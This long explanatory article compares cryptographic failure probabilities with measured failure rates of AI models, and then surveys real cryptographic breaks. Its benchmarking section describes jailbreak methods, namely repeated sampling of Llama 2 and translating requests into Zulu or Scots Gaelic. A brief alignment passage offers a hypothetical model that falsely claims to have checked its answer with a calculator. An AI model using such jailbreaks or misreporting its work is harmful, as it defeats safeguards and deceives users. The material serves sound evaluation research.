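# Negligible failure probabilities in cryptography and measured failure rates of trained models

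## What does a failure probability mean in cryptography, and what does it mean for a trained model?

Cryptographers design methods to keep data secret and intact when someone is trying to read or change it. They usually want an attacker's chance of success to be around 2^-128, which is a decimal point, 38 zeros and then a 3. A trained model, such as a chatbot or a program that labels photographs, gets its behaviour from adjustments that a computer makes while working through many examples. In general, nobody can tell from inspecting the model what it will do with a new input, so developers test it and count the failures. The rates they report range from tens of percent down to fractions of a percent.

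A failure probability of 2^-128 in cryptography and a failure rate of 1% for a trained model both give the chance that a system breaks a stated requirement. Such a chance needs a source of randomness, something that varies from one occasion to the next. Without it, the system would either always fail or never fail. Different things vary in the two fields, so it would be a mistake to divide 1% by 2^-128 and conclude that cryptography is 10^36 times as reliable.

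### Negligible probabilities and attackers with a budget

Suppose a user picks a secret key by flipping a fair coin 128 times. There are 2^128 possible keys, about 3.4 × 10^38. An attacker who can only guess has a 2^80 / 2^128 = 2^-48 chance of finding the key in 2^80 different guesses, or about one in 280 trillion. The attacker needs 2^127 guesses for an even chance. The key length here is the security parameter, the number a designer raises to make attacks harder. Each extra bit adds almost no work for the user but doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs for the same chance of success.

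Theorists call chances that shrink this fast negligible. A function of the security parameter n is negligible if, for every exponent c, it stays below 1/n^c once n is large enough. For example, 2^-n is negligible. It stays below 1/n^10 from n = 59 onward, and below 1/n^1000 from some larger n. The function 1/n^10 is not negligible, because it never falls below 1/n^11. The definition uses polynomials so that a negligible chance stays negligible when an attacker makes polynomially many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability 2^-n, the chance that at least one of n^5 attempts succeeds is at most n^5 × 2^-n, which is still negligible.

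The definition of "negligible" only restricts a function once n is large enough. A function that equals 1 for every n up to 10,000 and 2^-n after that is therefore negligible, but if it gave an attacker's chance of breaking a cipher with key length n, the cipher would be worthless at any key length people use. Engineers therefore work with concrete security, which states that no attacker with budget t succeeds with probability above ε, where t and ε are actual numbers. The budget can include computing time, memory, and the number of encrypted messages the attacker sees.

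Cryptographers measure success by the attacker's advantage, which is how much better the attacker does than someone without useful information. The probability of success alone would be misleading, because a coin toss guesses a secret bit correctly half the time. In the standard test for a cipher, the attacker gets access to either the real cipher with a random key or an ideal random scrambling of the same size, and has to tell which. The advantage is the difference between the probability of answering "real" when given the cipher and the probability of answering "real" when given the scrambling. An attacker who tosses a coin has an advantage of zero.

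DES is an old standard cipher with 56-bit keys and 64-bit blocks. An attacker can ask for the encryption of a single block, try all 2^56 keys, and answer "real" if one of them gives the same output. Against real DES, the answer is always "real". Against the ideal scrambling, the keys can match at most 2^56 of the 2^64 possible outputs, so the attacker wrongly answers "real" with probability at most 1/256. The advantage is therefore at least 0.996. But trying every key works against any cipher given enough time, so an advantage means very little unless the attacker's budget is also stated.

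The attacker's budget can change the failure probability enormously. *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* (2013) describes what a concrete conjecture would look like for AES, the standard cipher that replaced DES. It would state that an attacker who sees 2^50 outputs of the cipher and performs about 2^100 operations breaks it with probability at most 2^-21, or about one in two million. That bound is far larger than 2^-128, yet Galbraith writes in *Security levels in cryptography* that people expect AES to have 128 bits of security. Bits of security are the base-2 logarithm of the work an attack needs, so 128 bits means about 2^128 operations. The two statements are compatible because an attacker who does less than the full work has a correspondingly smaller chance of success.

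Galbraith shows why small probabilities matter in cryptography by comparing two algorithms that each succeed one time in 2^10, or about 0.1% of the time. A number-theory package whose algorithm has that success rate is useless, and the customer will buy another one, but an attack with the same success rate is fatal to a cryptographic scheme.

### Error rates and attack success rates

The basic measurement for a trained model is its test-set error rate, k/n, where n is the number of test inputs and k is the number the model gets wrong. This is an average-case rate, meaning that it estimates how often the model fails on inputs drawn the way the test inputs were. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes two things a test score could refer to. According to ExecutiveGov's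 summary, benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is an estimate for a wider population of similar questions. A developer who quotes a test score as evidence about deployment is relying on generalized accuracy, even if no one has estimated it.

Safety testers often use an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts in a test that make a model break a rule. A typical attack is the jailbreak, a prompt written to get an answer that the model would normally refuse to give. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) describe the common formula in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. Testers take n forbidden requests, allow up to K responses to each, and count a request as a success for the attacker if a judge approves any of its responses. The result is a fraction of requests, not of attempts, and it rises with K even if the attack gets no better.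 If each try works independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. When p is 1%, the chance is about 60% after 90 tries.

This mistake appears in published comparisons. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a paper that reported success rates of 89% for its own jailbreak and 31% for an older one, both against the same Llama 2 model. The paper's own method had 392 responses per request to choose from, while the older method had one. An attack that works 1% of the time per response would score 98% with 392 responses, so the two figures are little evidence of which attack is better.

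Repeating a request can matter more than wording it cleverly. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model without a jailbreak, and none counted as a success on a single try. When they sampled 100 responses to each request at an ordinary randomness setting, 25 of the requests produced at least one response that their strictest-sounding judge, a language model with written scoring rules, counted as harmful. Some of the 100-try output was incoherent or off topic, so the exact figure is somewhat doubtful. Still, the zero on the single-try test was clearly not evidence of a tiny failure probability.

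The measured failure rate also depends on the judge. In the same study, one attack translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate across three models was 96.0% under a keyword check, which counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, but 2.7% under the language-model judge. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 final responses only translated the request back into English, so they contained neither a refusal nor any help.

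For a single response per request, Chouldechova and colleagues show that if the true success probability is α, the measured rate averages α times the judge's hit rate plus (1 − α) times its false-alarm rate. In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems.

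In this formula, the measured rate equals the false-alarm rate when α is zero. If a judge wrongly flags one in a hundred responses, a model that never fails will have a measured failure rate of 1%. Nobody can establish a failure rate of one in a million with that judge, however many tests they run, unless someone checks the flagged cases by other means.

### Three differences

The two kinds of failure probability have different sources of chance. In the key example, the chance comes from coin flips that the designer specified and the attacker cannot see. The attacker may know everything else about the cipher and choose the messages to be encrypted without changing the probability, because it doesn't depend on the messages. With a trained model, the developer usually fixes the weights once, and the chance comes from drawing the test inputs. A 1% error rate then means that 1% of those inputs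 cause a failure, and if the model's output has no randomness, the same inputs will cause a failure every time. An attacker has no reason to draw inputs the way the tester did, and one who finds a failing input can make such a model fail with probability 1. Language models usually choose words partly at random, but as the Llama 2 experiment shows, anyone who can repeat a prompt gets another random draw.

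The two numbers also cover different attackers. A concrete security bound covers every attacker within the budget, including those with methods nobody has thought of yet, while an attack success rate covers only the attacks that somebody ran. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight, each with particular settings, and their table doesn't show how well a ninth would work. For image classifiers, according to Carlini's 2021 talk *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning*, a re-test of 13 published defences with attacks adjusted to each one broke all 13 and left accuracy under attack at roughly zero.

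The stronger kind of statement made in cryptography could in principle be made about learned systems too. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) adapts the cryptographic form of definition to classifiers. It calls learning computationally robust if no attacker from a given class can win a specified game with probability much better than some base value. Showing that a large model satisfies this definition is harder than writing it down.

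The two kinds of probability also rest on different evidence. Cryptographers derive a figure like 2^-128 by argument, because it is far too small to measure. At a billion trials a second, one expected success would take about 10^22 years. For pure key-guessing, the argument is just one guess divided by the number of possible keys. For a real cipher, it also assumes that no method is much better than guessing, and the support for that assumption is years of failed attempts to find one. For larger systems, cryptographers prove that breaking the whole would mean breaking some well-studied part, but they still have to assume that the part is secure. If the assumption is false, the figure is worthless, and a long record of smooth operation would not have revealed the problem.

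Failures can be counted without a theory of why the system works, which is an advantage when nobody has such a theory. But a small test gives only a coarse estimate of the failure rate. In a test of 50 requests, the smallest rate above zero is 2%. If Galbraith's fatal one-in-1,024 attack were tried once on each of 50 targets, there would be about a 95% chance of seeing no successes.

### The comparison by Evans and Carlini

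In his 2018 keynote *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?*, David Evans compared the fields in one table, listing a typical attack success probability for each and how common proofs are. Adversarial examples are inputs that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model makes a mistake. The next year, security researcher Nicholas Carlini added to the table the level at which each field would call a scheme broken, and included this version in *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*.

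| Field | Attack success probability (Evans) | Proofs (Evans) | Broken at (Carlini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 2^-128 | required | 2^-127 |
| Systems security | 2^-32 | common | 2^-20 |
| Adversarial machine learning | between 2^0 and 2^-1 | "making progress?" | 2^0 |

In cryptography, an attack counts as a break even if it only doubles the attacker's chance of success from one extremely small number to another. Such an attack has no practical use, but it shows that the designers' exact claim was wrong, which casts doubt on the reasoning behind it. In machine learning, people did not call a defence broken when it failed half the time, only when it failed every time.

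These older machine-learning figures describe image classifiers under attack in 2018 and 2019. Evans (2019) noted in a summer-school lecture, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, that even the 2^-1 figure assumed an "artificially limited adversary". Developers of current language models report much lower failure rates on many of their tests.

The table also mixes the chance of success per attempt with the total work of an attack. For a random key, either quantity can be calculated from the other, since a single guess succeeds with probability 2^-128 and near-certain success takes about 2^128 guesses. The 2^-1 for machine learning is the share of cases in which a whole attack, rather than a single guess, led to a wrong answer, using as many steps as the researchers allowed.

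A fairer comparison would be between the amounts of work the attacks require. In the 2019 lecture, Evans reports an attack on an image classifier that uses only the classifier's outputs. It produced the attacker's chosen wrong label in 95.4% of cases and used 45,166 queries per successful example. That is about 2^15.5 queries, so a cryptographer would say the classifier had 15 or 16 bits of security. The conversion is rough because a classifier query and a trial decryption take different amounts of work. But the classifier is more than 110 bits short of AES, and that gap is too large for this difference to close.

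### Converting between the units

Machine-learning results usually come as percentages, engineering targets as powers of ten, and cryptographic targets as powers of two. To convert a power of ten to a power of two, multiply the exponent by 3.32.

| Percentage | Power of ten | Power of two | One in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 × 10^-1 | 2^-1 | 2 |
| 1% | 10^-2 | 2^-6.6 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 10^-3 | about 2^-10 | 1,000 |
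| 0.0001% | 10^-6 | about 2^-20 | 1 million |
| 0.0000001% | 10^-9 | about 2^-30 | 1 billion |
| 2.3 × 10^-8 % | 2.3 × 10^-10 | 2^-32 | 4.3 billion |
| 3.6 × 10^-13 % | 3.6 × 10^-15 | 2^-48 | 280 trillion |
| 2.9 × 10^-37 % | 2.9 × 10^-39 | 2^-128 | 3.4 × 10^38 |

Reducing a model's failure rate from 1% to 0.1% takes a developer a lot of work, but this tenfold improvement is a little over three bits on the cryptographic scale.

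### Alignment-relevant properties

Only some of a model's failures are safety failures. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as the people responsible for them intend. An alignment-relevant property is a requirement on a model's conduct, such as not deceiving its user or not exceeding its permissions. A wrong answer to an algebra problem breaks no such requirement, but a model that falsely claims to have checked its answer with a calculator is deceiving its user, even if the answer is right.

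Some of these requirements are easy to make exact. Checking a log is enough to determine whether an agent sent an email to an address outside the company. Deception and harmful advice are much harder to define. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to alignment researchers, Carlini asked what mathematical function equals 1 whenever a model gives instructions for building a bomb and 0 otherwise, and admitted he didn't know how to write one. Cryptographers rarely have this problem, since the attacker either produces the key or doesn't. For a requirement like honesty, every measured failure rate includes the judge's own mistakes.

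Carlini also argued that attackers matter even to people who mainly worry about accidents, because if someone deliberately trying to make a model deceive its user cannot do it, it will not happen by chance either. This argument holds for the strongest possible attacker but is weaker for the attackers in an actual test, since a model may meet situations in a year of use that no tester thought to set up.

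## Why does cryptography aim for 2^-128, and where does it accept more?

The acceptable failure probability depends mainly on how often an attacker can try. If each of Q attempts succeeds with probability p, the overall chance of success is at most Q × p, so a designer can keep it within a limit ε by making p no larger than ε/Q. Q is hard to estimate, and it can be as low as 3 or higher than 2^80.

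### Guessing on the attacker's own machines

Suppose an attacker has copied an encrypted file and knows how it begins, because all files of that type begin the same way. The attacker can decrypt the first block with one key after another until the expected text comes out. Cryptographers call this offline guessing. The owner cannot notice the guesses or slow them down, so the only limit is the attacker's computing power.

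A billion machines that each test a billion keys a second would test 2^80 keys in two weeks, 2^112 in about 165 million years, and 2^128 in about 11 trillion years. NIST's draft *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025) requires at least 112 bits of security for protecting new government data. According to the summary in *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation*, NIST accepts 112 bits until 2030 and requires at least 128 after that.

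Retiring 112 bits makes sense even though the search would take 165 million years, because that estimate assumes today's computers and a single target. An attacker can store encrypted messages now and attack them decades later, so NIST asks designers to choose a strength that will last as long as the data needs protection. If computing power doubles every two years, someone who can make 2^80 guesses today could make 2^95 in thirty years.

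The attacker may also accept any user's key. Suppose a million users (about 2^20) have each encrypted the same known block under their own key. The attacker can encrypt that block with a guessed key and compare the result with all million ciphertexts, so each guess is a million times as likely to succeed. With 2^95 guesses at 112-bit keys, the attacker would expect to find 2^95 × 2^20 / 2^112 = 8 keys. With the same number of guesses at 128-bit keys, the chance of finding one is 2^-13, or about one in 8,000.

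Good protocols mix a different random value into each user's messages, which stops an attacker from checking one guess against all users at once. But a cipher's designer can't be sure that every protocol will do this, and adding 16 bits to the key is easier than determining whether anyone will need them.

The 128-bit target refers to the attacker's work, and keys often have to be longer than 128 bits to meet it. Triple DES uses three 56-bit keys, 168 bits in all, but NIST credits it with only 112 bits of security because some attacks are faster than trying every combination. For the public-key method RSA, NIST equates 128 bits of security with a 3,072-bit number, because factoring such a number is far easier than trying all possible factors.

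A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. It needs 256 bits of output to give 128 bits of security against an attacker who wants two files with the same fingerprint. The attacker can compare each new fingerprint with all the earlier ones, so 2^128 fingerprints make about 2^255 pairs. Each pair matches with probability 2^-256, so the attacker has about a 40% chance of finding a match.

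### The best published attack on AES

AES with a 128-bit key has slightly less than 128 bits of security. The best published attacks on the full cipher with a single unknown key, called biclique attacks, still test every key, but they save time by sorting the keys into groups and reusing calculations that keys in a group share. *Revisiting the Biclique Attack on the AES* (de Carvalho and Kowada) describes a version with 2^16 keys in each group, in which the attacker redoes only 79 of the cipher's 200 table lookups for each key. The attack takes as long as 2^126.69 encryptions, about 2.5 times as fast as plain guessing, and needs only one block whose encryption the attacker knows.

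Another version takes 2^125.64 encryptions, but the attacker must first obtain the encryptions of all 2^128 possible blocks, which would already let them decrypt any block by looking it up.

Even the slower version counts as a break by the strict standard in Carlini's table, but NIST has kept AES-128. Regenscheid (2026), presenting NIST's plans in March, listed ciphers with at least 128 bits of security against ordinary computers as still approved, and NIST's draft guidance puts AES-128 in that class. The attack would reduce the 11 trillion years in the earlier example to a little over 4 trillion, which makes no practical difference to the cipher's users.

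The word "published" is necessary because Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on December 5 that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They did not name the algorithms.

AES scrambles each block in ten rounds, and researchers have made more progress against versions with fewer rounds. Nasr and Carlini's *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box* presents an attack on seven rounds that a language model discovered on its own. The attack takes between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4 steps, while the previous best with the same amount of data took 2^99. But the attacker also needs the encryptions of 2^105 chosen blocks, which only someone who holds the key can produce. At a billion blocks a second, the key holder would need more than a quadrillion years to produce them, and faster computers on the attacker's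 side would not shorten that time.

### When someone else controls the attempts

A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, so if it were the only secret protecting an encrypted file, an ordinary computer could try them all in moments. A PIN is enough for a bank card because the card or the bank checks every guess and typically blocks the card after three wrong ones. Guessing a card's PIN is an example of online guessing, where each attempt needs a response from a person or device that the attacker doesn't control.

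A thief who steals a card with a random four-digit PIN has a 3 in 10,000 chance of guessing the PIN in three tries. With a thousand stolen cards, the chance of guessing at least one PIN is about 26%. Banks can accept this risk because withdrawal limits cap the loss and the owner can cancel the card. A PIN as hard to guess as an AES key would need 39 digits, and few customers would remember it. But the short PIN is safe only if the card reliably locks after three wrong guesses, because a thief who could reset the count would need at most 10,000 tries.

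Cryptographers accept a larger failure probability for similar reasons in secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. Danish sugar beet farmers used it in an auction of production contracts because they did not want to reveal their costs to Danisco, the only company in Denmark that processed the beets.

Protocols of this kind often have two security parameters. Designers typically choose 128 bits or more for anything an attacker could work on offline, such as the encryption. For cheating that can only succeed during the live exchange, they often choose a statistical security parameter of 40, which means a cheater succeeds with probability at most 2^-40, about one in a trillion, regardless of computing power.

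In one design, the sender prepares 40 scrambled copies of the calculation and commits to them. The receiver then flips a coin for each copy to decide whether to open and check it or to use it. A dishonest sender succeeds only if all the opened copies are good and all the others are bad, which requires predicting all 40 coin flips. A faster computer doesn't help, because the flips happen after the sender has committed. A receiver who opens a bad copy knows that the sender cheated and can stop.

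With this design, each extra bit of security requires another copy of the calculation, so going from 2^-40 to 2^-128 would more than triple the work. It would reduce the risk very little if the parties run the protocol only a few times. A service that ran a billion sessions, with an attempt to cheat in each, would have about a 0.1% chance of at least one success at 2^-40. Designers who find that risk too high can use 80 copies.

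### Decryption failures in ML-KEM

ML-KEM is a NIST standard for agreeing on a secret key over a public channel, and cryptographers expect it to withstand quantum computers. Alice publishes one key and keeps another private. Bob uses the published key to produce a shared secret and a ciphertext, and Alice uses her private key to recover the secret from the ciphertext. In rare cases she recovers the wrong secret, even though both followed the protocol and nobody interfered.

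This can happen because the method hides information under random noise. Roughly, Bob places each of 256 bits on a circle of 3,329 numbers, at 0 for a zero and about halfway round for a one. Alice receives a noisy position for each bit and rounds it to the nearer of those two points. If the noise in any position exceeds about 832, a quarter of the circle, she gets that bit wrong and her key doesn't match Bob's. Designers could remove the failures by using less noise or larger numbers, but this would make the scheme easier to attack or less efficient.

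NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Key-Encapsulation Mechanism Standard* (2024) gives a failure probability of 2^-138.8 for the smallest parameter set, ML-KEM-512, 2^-164.8 for ML-KEM-768 and 2^-174.8 for ML-KEM-1024. These probabilities are over the random values that Alice and Bob draw, and they assume that the scheme's hash functions behave like random functions. By 2025, researchers had proved only weaker bounds of 2^-80 for ML-KEM-768 and 2^-95 for ML-KEM-1024.

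Honest users don't need a rate anywhere near this low. If ten billion people each made a billion connections with ML-KEM-512, the chance of one or more failures would be about 2 × 10^-23. A failure would also do them little harm, since they could try again.

The designers needed such a low rate because failures help an attacker. Whether the noise crosses the threshold depends on how Bob's random values combine with Alice's private key. An attacker who acts as Bob knows those values, so every failure the attacker notices reveals something about the key. *(One) failure is not an option* (D'Anvers, Rossi and Virdia, 2019) explains that a large number of failures can let an attacker recover the key, and shows how to use the first failure to find others faster. *Decryption failure is more likely after success* (Bindel and Schanck, 2019) points out that even correct decryptions leak a little information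 about the key, because each one makes some private keys less likely.

A decryption failure attack resembles online guessing in that Alice has to process every ciphertext. D'Anvers and Batsleer report in *Multitarget Decryption Failure Attacks and their Application to Saber and Kyber* that NIST limited attacks on the candidates for its standard to 2^64 such queries per target. Alice would need 585 years to answer that many at a billion a second. A failure rate of 2^-100 would then seem low enough, since 2^64 random ciphertexts would produce a failure with probability of only 2^-36.

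But an attacker can do much of the work offline. The attacker generates huge numbers of ciphertexts, calculates how likely each is to fail, and sends Alice only the ones most likely to fail. *On the impact of decryption failures* (D'Anvers, Vercauteren and Verbauwhede, 2018) calls this technique failure boosting. The attacker has to keep generating ciphertexts until an unusually noisy one turns up, because ML-KEM derives Bob's random values from a hash of the message, and Alice's software rejects any ciphertext that doesn't match.

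The failure rate puts a lower bound on the work this search takes. Suppose an attacker wants to find one failure in ML-KEM-512 with 2^64 queries. Each ciphertext sent to Alice then has to fail with probability about 2^-64. At most one in 2^74.8 ciphertexts can be that likely to fail, because otherwise they alone would push the overall failure rate above 2^-138.8. The attacker therefore has to generate at least 2^74.8 ciphertexts to find one, and 2^64 times as many, or 2^138.8, to find enough for all the queries.

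The same calculation works for any number of queries. On ordinary computers, and for a typical private key, finding a first failure takes total work of at least one over the failure rate. With a failure rate of 2^-100, that work could be as low as 2^100, well short of 128 bits. The failure probability therefore has to be about as small as the chance of guessing a key, even though failures happen by accident on Alice's side.

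A quantum computer could speed up the offline search, but not Alice's replies. For Saber, a similar candidate for the standard, D'Anvers and Batsleer calculate that attacks of this kind could in theory reduce security against quantum computers from 172 bits to 145 in specific circumstances. They doubt that such an attack is practical. PQShield (2026) evaluated ML-KEM and called its failure rate negligible and operationally safe.

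### Attempts and consequences

The overall risk in each case is the chance per attempt multiplied by a plausible number of attempts. The ML-KEM row assumes ordinary ciphertexts, without failure boosting.

| What the attacker needs | Who limits the attempts | Attempts | Chance per attempt | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AES-128 key | nobody | 2^80 | 2^-128 | 2^-48 |
| A decryption failure in ML-KEM-512 | the key's owner | 2^64 | 2^-138.8 | 2^-74.8 |
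| Undetected cheating in a multi-party computation | the other parties | 1 | 2^-40 | 2^-40 |
| The PIN of a stolen bank card | the card or the bank | 3 | 1 in 10,000 | about 2^-12 |

Designers accept a much higher overall chance of a guessed PIN than of a guessed AES key, partly because the consequences differ. A bank can refund a customer, but nobody can make a message secret again after an attacker has read it, and one key may protect years of messages. The chance is also easier to lower for a key, because a longer AES key takes little extra computation, while a longer PIN is a nuisance every time someone uses it.

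The useful part of cryptography to copy is its method of deriving a target. Someone setting a target for an AI service would also have to estimate the number of attempts and the harm that one success could do. The method gives a chance of 2^-128 for a secret that anyone can attack offline for decades, provided that the key is random and nobody finds a much better attack.

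## How often does deployed cryptography actually fail?

Deployed cryptography fails far more often than a figure like 2^-128 suggests, though almost never because someone guesses a key. The figure holds only if the underlying mathematical problem is as hard as cryptographers assume, the proof linking the system to that problem is correct, and the software or chip follows the design, including by drawing keys at random. Researchers have counted failures of the first and third conditions. Nearly half of the designs in one competition turned out to be weaker than the rules required, and in 2012 about one web server in 200 had a key that outsiders could work out.

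### How SIKE fell

Like ML-KEM, SIKE was a method for agreeing on a secret key. Alice and Bob both start from a public elliptic curve, a type of curve with a rule for adding its points. Each follows a secret path through an enormous network of such curves and publishes the curve where the path ends. An eavesdropper sees where each path starts and ends but has to find the path itself, and nobody knew a fast way to do that. To reach a common result, Alice and Bob each also publish where their path sends a few agreed points.

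Castryck and Decru (2023), in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, trace SIDH, the key exchange method on which SIKE is built, to 2011. For eleven years the best general attack took about p^(1/4) steps, where p is the prime that sets the size of the system. In the smallest version of SIKE that NIST considered, p has 434 bits, so an attacker needed about 2^108 steps. On July 5, 2022, NIST moved SIKE into the fourth round of its competition for quantum-resistant standards. By the end of the month, Castryck and Decru had posted a program that found the secret key for this version in less than an hour. A later version of the program took about ten minutes on a single processor core, or roughly 2^41 elementary operations.

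The program uses a theorem from 1997 to exploit the extra points. It doesn't solve the problem of finding a path when only the two end curves are public. The mistake was to assume that publishing the extra points was safe.

A larger security parameter would hardly have helped, since longer keys protect against attacks whose running time the designer already knows how to estimate. Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, gives attack times of about 2, 8 and 20 hours for the three larger versions, the last of which was meant to be as strong as AES with a 256-bit key.

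Dustin Moody, who ran the competition at NIST, said "we didn't see any cracks" before this attack, according to Inside Quantum Technology's *Moody*. But Castryck and Decru list earlier attacks that had given some warning, on variants with unbalanced parameters and on uses of the scheme in which one side reused its key. The SIKE team now says on NIST's website that nobody should use SIKE.

### Bernstein's count of broken designs

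SIKE was one of 69 complete submissions that NIST posted in 2017. Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, checked which of them had been broken by November 1, 2023. He called a design broken if published work showed that its smallest proposed version was easier to break than AES-128. Where the difficulty of an attack was unclear, he counted the design as unbroken.

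| Group of designs | Number | Broken by November 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Unbroken at the end of round 1 | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Chosen by NIST for round 2 | 28 | 10 | 36% |

The breaks vary in severity. For 20 of the 33 designs, someone had demonstrated an attack or shown that one would be very fast. Breaking Rainbow, a signature scheme, took a weekend on a laptop. At the other extreme, an attack on EMBLEM would take an estimated 2^121 operations, which is still infeasible.

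The 36% failure rate is surprising because NIST chose those 28 designs after a year of public attacks, yet only 2 of the 20 designs that were unbroken when NIST dropped them had been broken by 2023. Bernstein suggests that NIST may have favoured speed over security, or that its choice drew more attackers to the designs it kept. The ten failures also came from only six attacks, since one attack broke four related designs and another broke two, so the sample is smaller than it looks.

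Bernstein entered the competition and is a harsh critic of NIST, but he names an attack for every design he counts, so anyone can check the tally. His percentages describe new proposals, so they would be a poor estimate for AES, which has survived more than 25 years of attacks, or for ML-KEM, whose original version was among the 18 round-2 choices that had not been broken. But he warns that the true rates could be much higher, because a design without a published attack may still be breakable.

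### The findings of late 2026

In the second half of 2026, AI models found several new attacks on very different targets. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. The attack did not affect any production system.

On November 30 Anthropic published a quantum attack on structured lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and ML-KEM relies on the difficulty of certain problems about such grids. Structured lattices have an extra algebraic pattern that makes the system more efficient but gives attackers something to exploit. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), for a fixed number of structured components, the attack's running time grows like n^O(log n), where n is the size of each component.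 Cryptographers had expected it to grow much faster.

The attack is worthless at the sizes used in practice. CIRG estimates that it would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations even against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and of ML-DSA, NIST's matching signature standard. The speedup comes from increasing n, but both standards fix n at 256 and reach higher security levels by adding components.

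Anthropic told CIRG that it had found no better attack with ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. CIRG expects the new attack to improve, but it is unclear whether any improvement will matter at practical sizes. NIST (2026) said on December 3 that it remained confident in its standards.

The December announcements concern other algorithms. On December 2, the White House cyber office (ONCD) and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and are unrelated to the lattice papers. Both companies moved up the replacement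 of their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027.

No official statement names the algorithms, but the NSA's advice contains clues. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) notes that the NSA told operators to look for elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, two of the larger ones, but accepted 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap. He concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Steven Bellovin reaches a similar conclusion in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026).

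If they are right, this is a much bigger failure than SIKE's. A 256-bit curve should give 128 bits of security, because the best published general attack takes about 2^128 steps. Valsorda writes that two such curves secure most of the connections that do not yet use post-quantum methods. Bellovin recalls that the NSA was urging people to adopt elliptic curves in 2005, so the assumption that they were secure had held up under more than twenty years of public scrutiny. Neither the companies nor the government has said how many operations the new attack takes, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the 128-bit security remains.

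### Wrong proofs

A security proof can fail even when its underlying assumption is true. OCB2 is a method for encrypting long messages with a cipher such as AES while detecting any tampering. Its security proof was published in 2004, and it became part of an international standard in 2009. *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue, Iwata and colleagues, 2019) showed that an attacker could forge messages and recover the contents of encrypted ones without exploiting any weakness in AES. The proof relied on a component that is secure only under certain restrictions, which OCB2 did not always meet.

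Nobody knows how often deployed cryptography fails. Bernstein mentions a survey that found many failures among systems labeled "provably secure", but no one has counted how many such systems exist, so their failure rate can't be calculated. A rough substitute is the retraction rate of scientific papers. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers in biomedical journals would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They treat this as a lower bound on the rate of serious errors, since many flawed papers are never retracted. The error rate for mathematical proofs may be higher or lower.

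### Keys that share a prime

The best measurements of implementation failures come from RSA keys. An RSA public key contains a large number that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can compute the private key. In 2012 nobody had publicly factored a 1,024-bit RSA number, a common size at the time. But if two keys share a prime, an attacker can find it almost instantly by computing the greatest common divisor of the two numbers. For example, the greatest common divisor of 77 and 91 is 7, and dividing by 7 gives the other factors, 11 and 13.

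With proper randomness, two RSA keys should never share a prime. There are about 2^502 primes of the right size for a 1,024-bit key. Ten million keys contain 20 million primes, or about 2^48 pairs, so the chance that any two primes match is below 2^-450.

Two groups collected millions of keys and looked for matches among them. Heninger, Durumeric and colleagues (2012), in *Mining Your Ps and Qs*, could compute the private RSA keys of 0.50% of the web servers they found offering encrypted connections. Lenstra, Hughes and colleagues (2012), in *Ron was wrong, Whit is right*, found that two in every thousand RSA numbers they collected offered no security.

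Many of the weak keys came from routers, firewalls and similar devices that generated a key when they first started up, before they had gathered enough unpredictable data. Two devices of the same model could start in the same internal state and pick the same first prime. If their timing then differed slightly, they picked different second primes, and anyone who compared the two public keys could find the shared prime and break both.

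The problem persisted after the researchers warned manufacturers. In *Weak Keys Remain Widespread in Network Devices*, Hastings, Fried and Heninger (2016) extracted 81 million distinct RSA keys from scans made between 2010 and 2016 and factored more than 313,000 of them, about 0.4%. They saw little sign that owners of affected devices had installed fixes.

*Factoring RSA Keys in the IoT Era* (Kilgallin and Vasko, 2019) examined 75 million RSA certificates from the internet and found that 1 in 172 had a key that shared a factor with another. In a sample of 100 million certificates from public logs, which mostly record those of ordinary websites, only 5 did. The two rates differ by a factor of more than 100,000 even though the mathematics is the same. Kilgallin and Vasko attribute the gap overwhelmingly to internet-connected devices.

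These rates are lower limits on the share of keys that are weak, because the method finds a weak key only if the researchers also collected another key that shares a prime with it. The method also misses every other kind of implementation error.

### Adding the chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues give a formula for combining a calculated probability with doubts about the calculation. Let X be the event that an attacker breaks the system, and let A mean that the argument for its security is sound. Here A covers the assumption, the proof and the implementation. Then

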